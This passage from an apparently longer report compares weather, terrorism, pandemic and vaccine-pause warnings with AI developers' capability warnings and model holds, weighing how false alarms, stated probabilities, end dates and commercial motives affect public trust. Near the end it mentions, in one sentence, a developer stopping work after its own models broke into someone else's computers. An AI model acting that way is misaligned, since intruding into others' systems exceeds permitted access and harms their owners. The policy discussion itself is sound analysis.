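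InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment on ice warnings with 354 participants. False alarms made people less likely to follow the advice, a statistically significant effect of moderate size. But Lim and colleagues note in their summary that a lower false-alarm rate did not reliably restore compliance. People were more likely to trust and follow warnings that included the probability of ice.

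Giving a probability changes what counts as a mistake. Advice to salt the roads looks wrong if no ice forms, but a forecast of a 30% chance of ice means the roads will probably stay clear. That forecast is wrong only if ice forms on much more or less than 30% of the days with that forecast. Participants who were given a probability also had to weigh the risk themselves, so they had less reason to blame the adviser.

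The experiment used short rounds and quick feedback, and it did not involve real roads. However, its results agree with Howard and colleagues' survey of firms around Dallas and Fort Worth, in which the firms' answers varied with the probability stated in a tornado warning.

### Two alert scales that officials replaced

In 2002, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism, from green to red. Over the next nine years, the national level never fell below yellow, the middle of the scale. People could not tell from a colour what the threat was, where it was or what they should do, and they could not find out afterwards whether the warning had been justified. Officials also had little reason to lower the level, since they would take the blame if an attack followed.

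In 2011, the government replaced the colours with alerts that describe a specific threat, advise people what to do and expire on a stated date unless officials renew them.

The new system's requirements for issuing an alert were so strict that the government issued none in its first four years. In December 2015, the government added a looser kind of notice, the bulletin, for general concerns, and it replaced each expiring bulletin with another until 2018. An expiry date does little if renewal becomes a habit, so renewal has to require new evidence. The episode shows what officials believed had gone wrong, but not whether the public trusted the new alerts more.

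The World Health Organization (WHO) had a different problem with its influenza scale in 2009. On 11 June it declared phase 6, the highest level, because a new H1N1 virus was spreading within communities in more than one region of the world. The phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. Most patients had a mild illness, but many people thought "phase 6" meant an exceptionally deadly disease.

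The WHO's 2009 declaration of an H1N1 flu pandemic was correct by its own definition of a pandemic, and later estimates put deaths in the first year at about 150,000 to 575,000. Yet some governments had tied vaccine contracts to the declaration and ended up with far more doses than people wanted. Critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger, and some alleged that vaccine manufacturers had influenced the organization. In 2013, the WHO moved to a simpler set of pandemic phases and separated them from the measures that each country should take.

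Capability thresholds for AI could produce the same misunderstanding. OpenAI's designation of Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity described what the model could do, not how likely anyone was to use it for an attack or how much the safeguards reduced that chance. If a year passes without a disaster, people may call the designation a false alarm even though it was accurate. A developer could avoid much of this by publishing separate figures for the model's ability and the risk that remains after safeguards.

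### Which practices the evidence supports

Stating a probability is the practice with the best support, from an experiment and a survey of firms, but it is also the one AI developers follow least. A developer that can't calculate an exact figure can still publish a range and explain how it made the estimate. A hospital would learn more from "between 5% and 20%" than from "we cannot rule it out".

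The evidence for publishing the review is weaker. In the vaccine case, the committee published its data and its reasons, including those of the members who voted against, and general confidence held up. Salmon and colleagues suggest that attitudes are more resilient when officials investigate openly, and found that people's reactions depended on how much they trusted the health authorities. But no country ran the same pause with a secret review, so nobody can say how much the openness contributed. The agencies did time the release well, publishing the evidence as they resumed vaccination, while OpenAI published its evidence for restarting its models three weeks after the restart.

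Saying in advance what would end the measure also worked well in the vaccine pause, but mainly by making officials decide quickly. The agencies set a meeting and kept to it. The effect on trust is harder to judge because none of these studies compared holds with and without a stated condition. The argument for a condition is that it lets people check a warning afterwards, which they could not do with GPT-2 or a yellow alert.

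The evidence for end dates is even weaker. The reform of the terrorism scale shows that a warning without an end date can last for years, but not that people are more likely to believe a warning that has one.

It is plausible, though not established, that it might help if officials told people afterwards that a warning was false and explained why. The Weather Service had no regular way of doing this when Trainor and colleagues wrote. In their interviews, 41% of people defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning that did not come true, and 35% as a warning that nobody had good reason to give. An explanation might move people from the second view to the first. People who trusted their local forecasters also thought false alarms were rarer, although their trust may have led them to think so.

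Another plausible practice is to limit a measure to the people at greatest risk. The vaccine committee rejected an age limit, partly because it would have been harder to administer and would have reduced people's choice. Publishing a running count of false alarms would help outsiders judge a developer's monitors, but it might not improve public trust, since people in the tornado surveys had little idea how many false alarms they had experienced.

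Raising the threshold to avoid embarrassment has the least support. Roulston and Smith's argument for it depends on how intolerant people are of false alarms, and the tornado studies have conflicting results on that.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

People in the southeastern study lived in counties that had received about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, so they could learn about false alarms from repeated experience. The public has had only a few prominent warnings about particular AI models, so one case can shape opinion for years, as GPT-2 has. Each warning also concerns a different model. A county's tornadoes in 2016 were much like its tornadoes in 2011, but a false alarm about a model that writes fake news is weak evidence about a model that breaks into computers.

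Tornado warnings are also settled quickly, since everybody knows by the next morning whether a tornado came. Most warnings about AI stay unsettled, as the one about GPT-2 has, so people can keep whichever opinion they started with. The vaccine is a better comparison, because officials kept counting cases after they lifted the pause and changed their advice twice based on the counts. A developer could likewise keep testing a model after releasing it and publish the results.

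Warnings about AI models also have a different audience. The first people to act on them are often regulators, security teams and large customers, who have days or weeks to decide and can ask for evidence. A family under a tornado warning has a few minutes and can't examine the radar data. The firms that Howard and colleagues surveyed are closer to the AI audience than the households are. Experts may forgive an honest mistake more readily because they can see why the developer made it. But they can also spot an exaggeration sooner, and their criticism reaches the public through the press.

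The most serious difference is that AI developers usually issue warnings about their own products, and such a warning also advertises the product. The CDC and the FDA did not sell the vaccine they paused. The Weather Service earns nothing from a frightening forecast, yet some people interviewed after tornado warnings thought that forecasters had lied to them. The allegations against the WHO show that people can suspect a commercial motive even when a warning was accurate. A company should expect to lose more trust from a false alarm than a public agency would.

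Some holds are less open to this suspicion. When a developer stops work because its own models have broken into someone else's computers, the announcement embarrasses it and the delay helps its rivals. A warning from an outside tester such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute would be even more credible, but independence removes only the doubt about motive. The US government had no model to sell when it restricted Fable 5, and Anthropic still disputed the warning.
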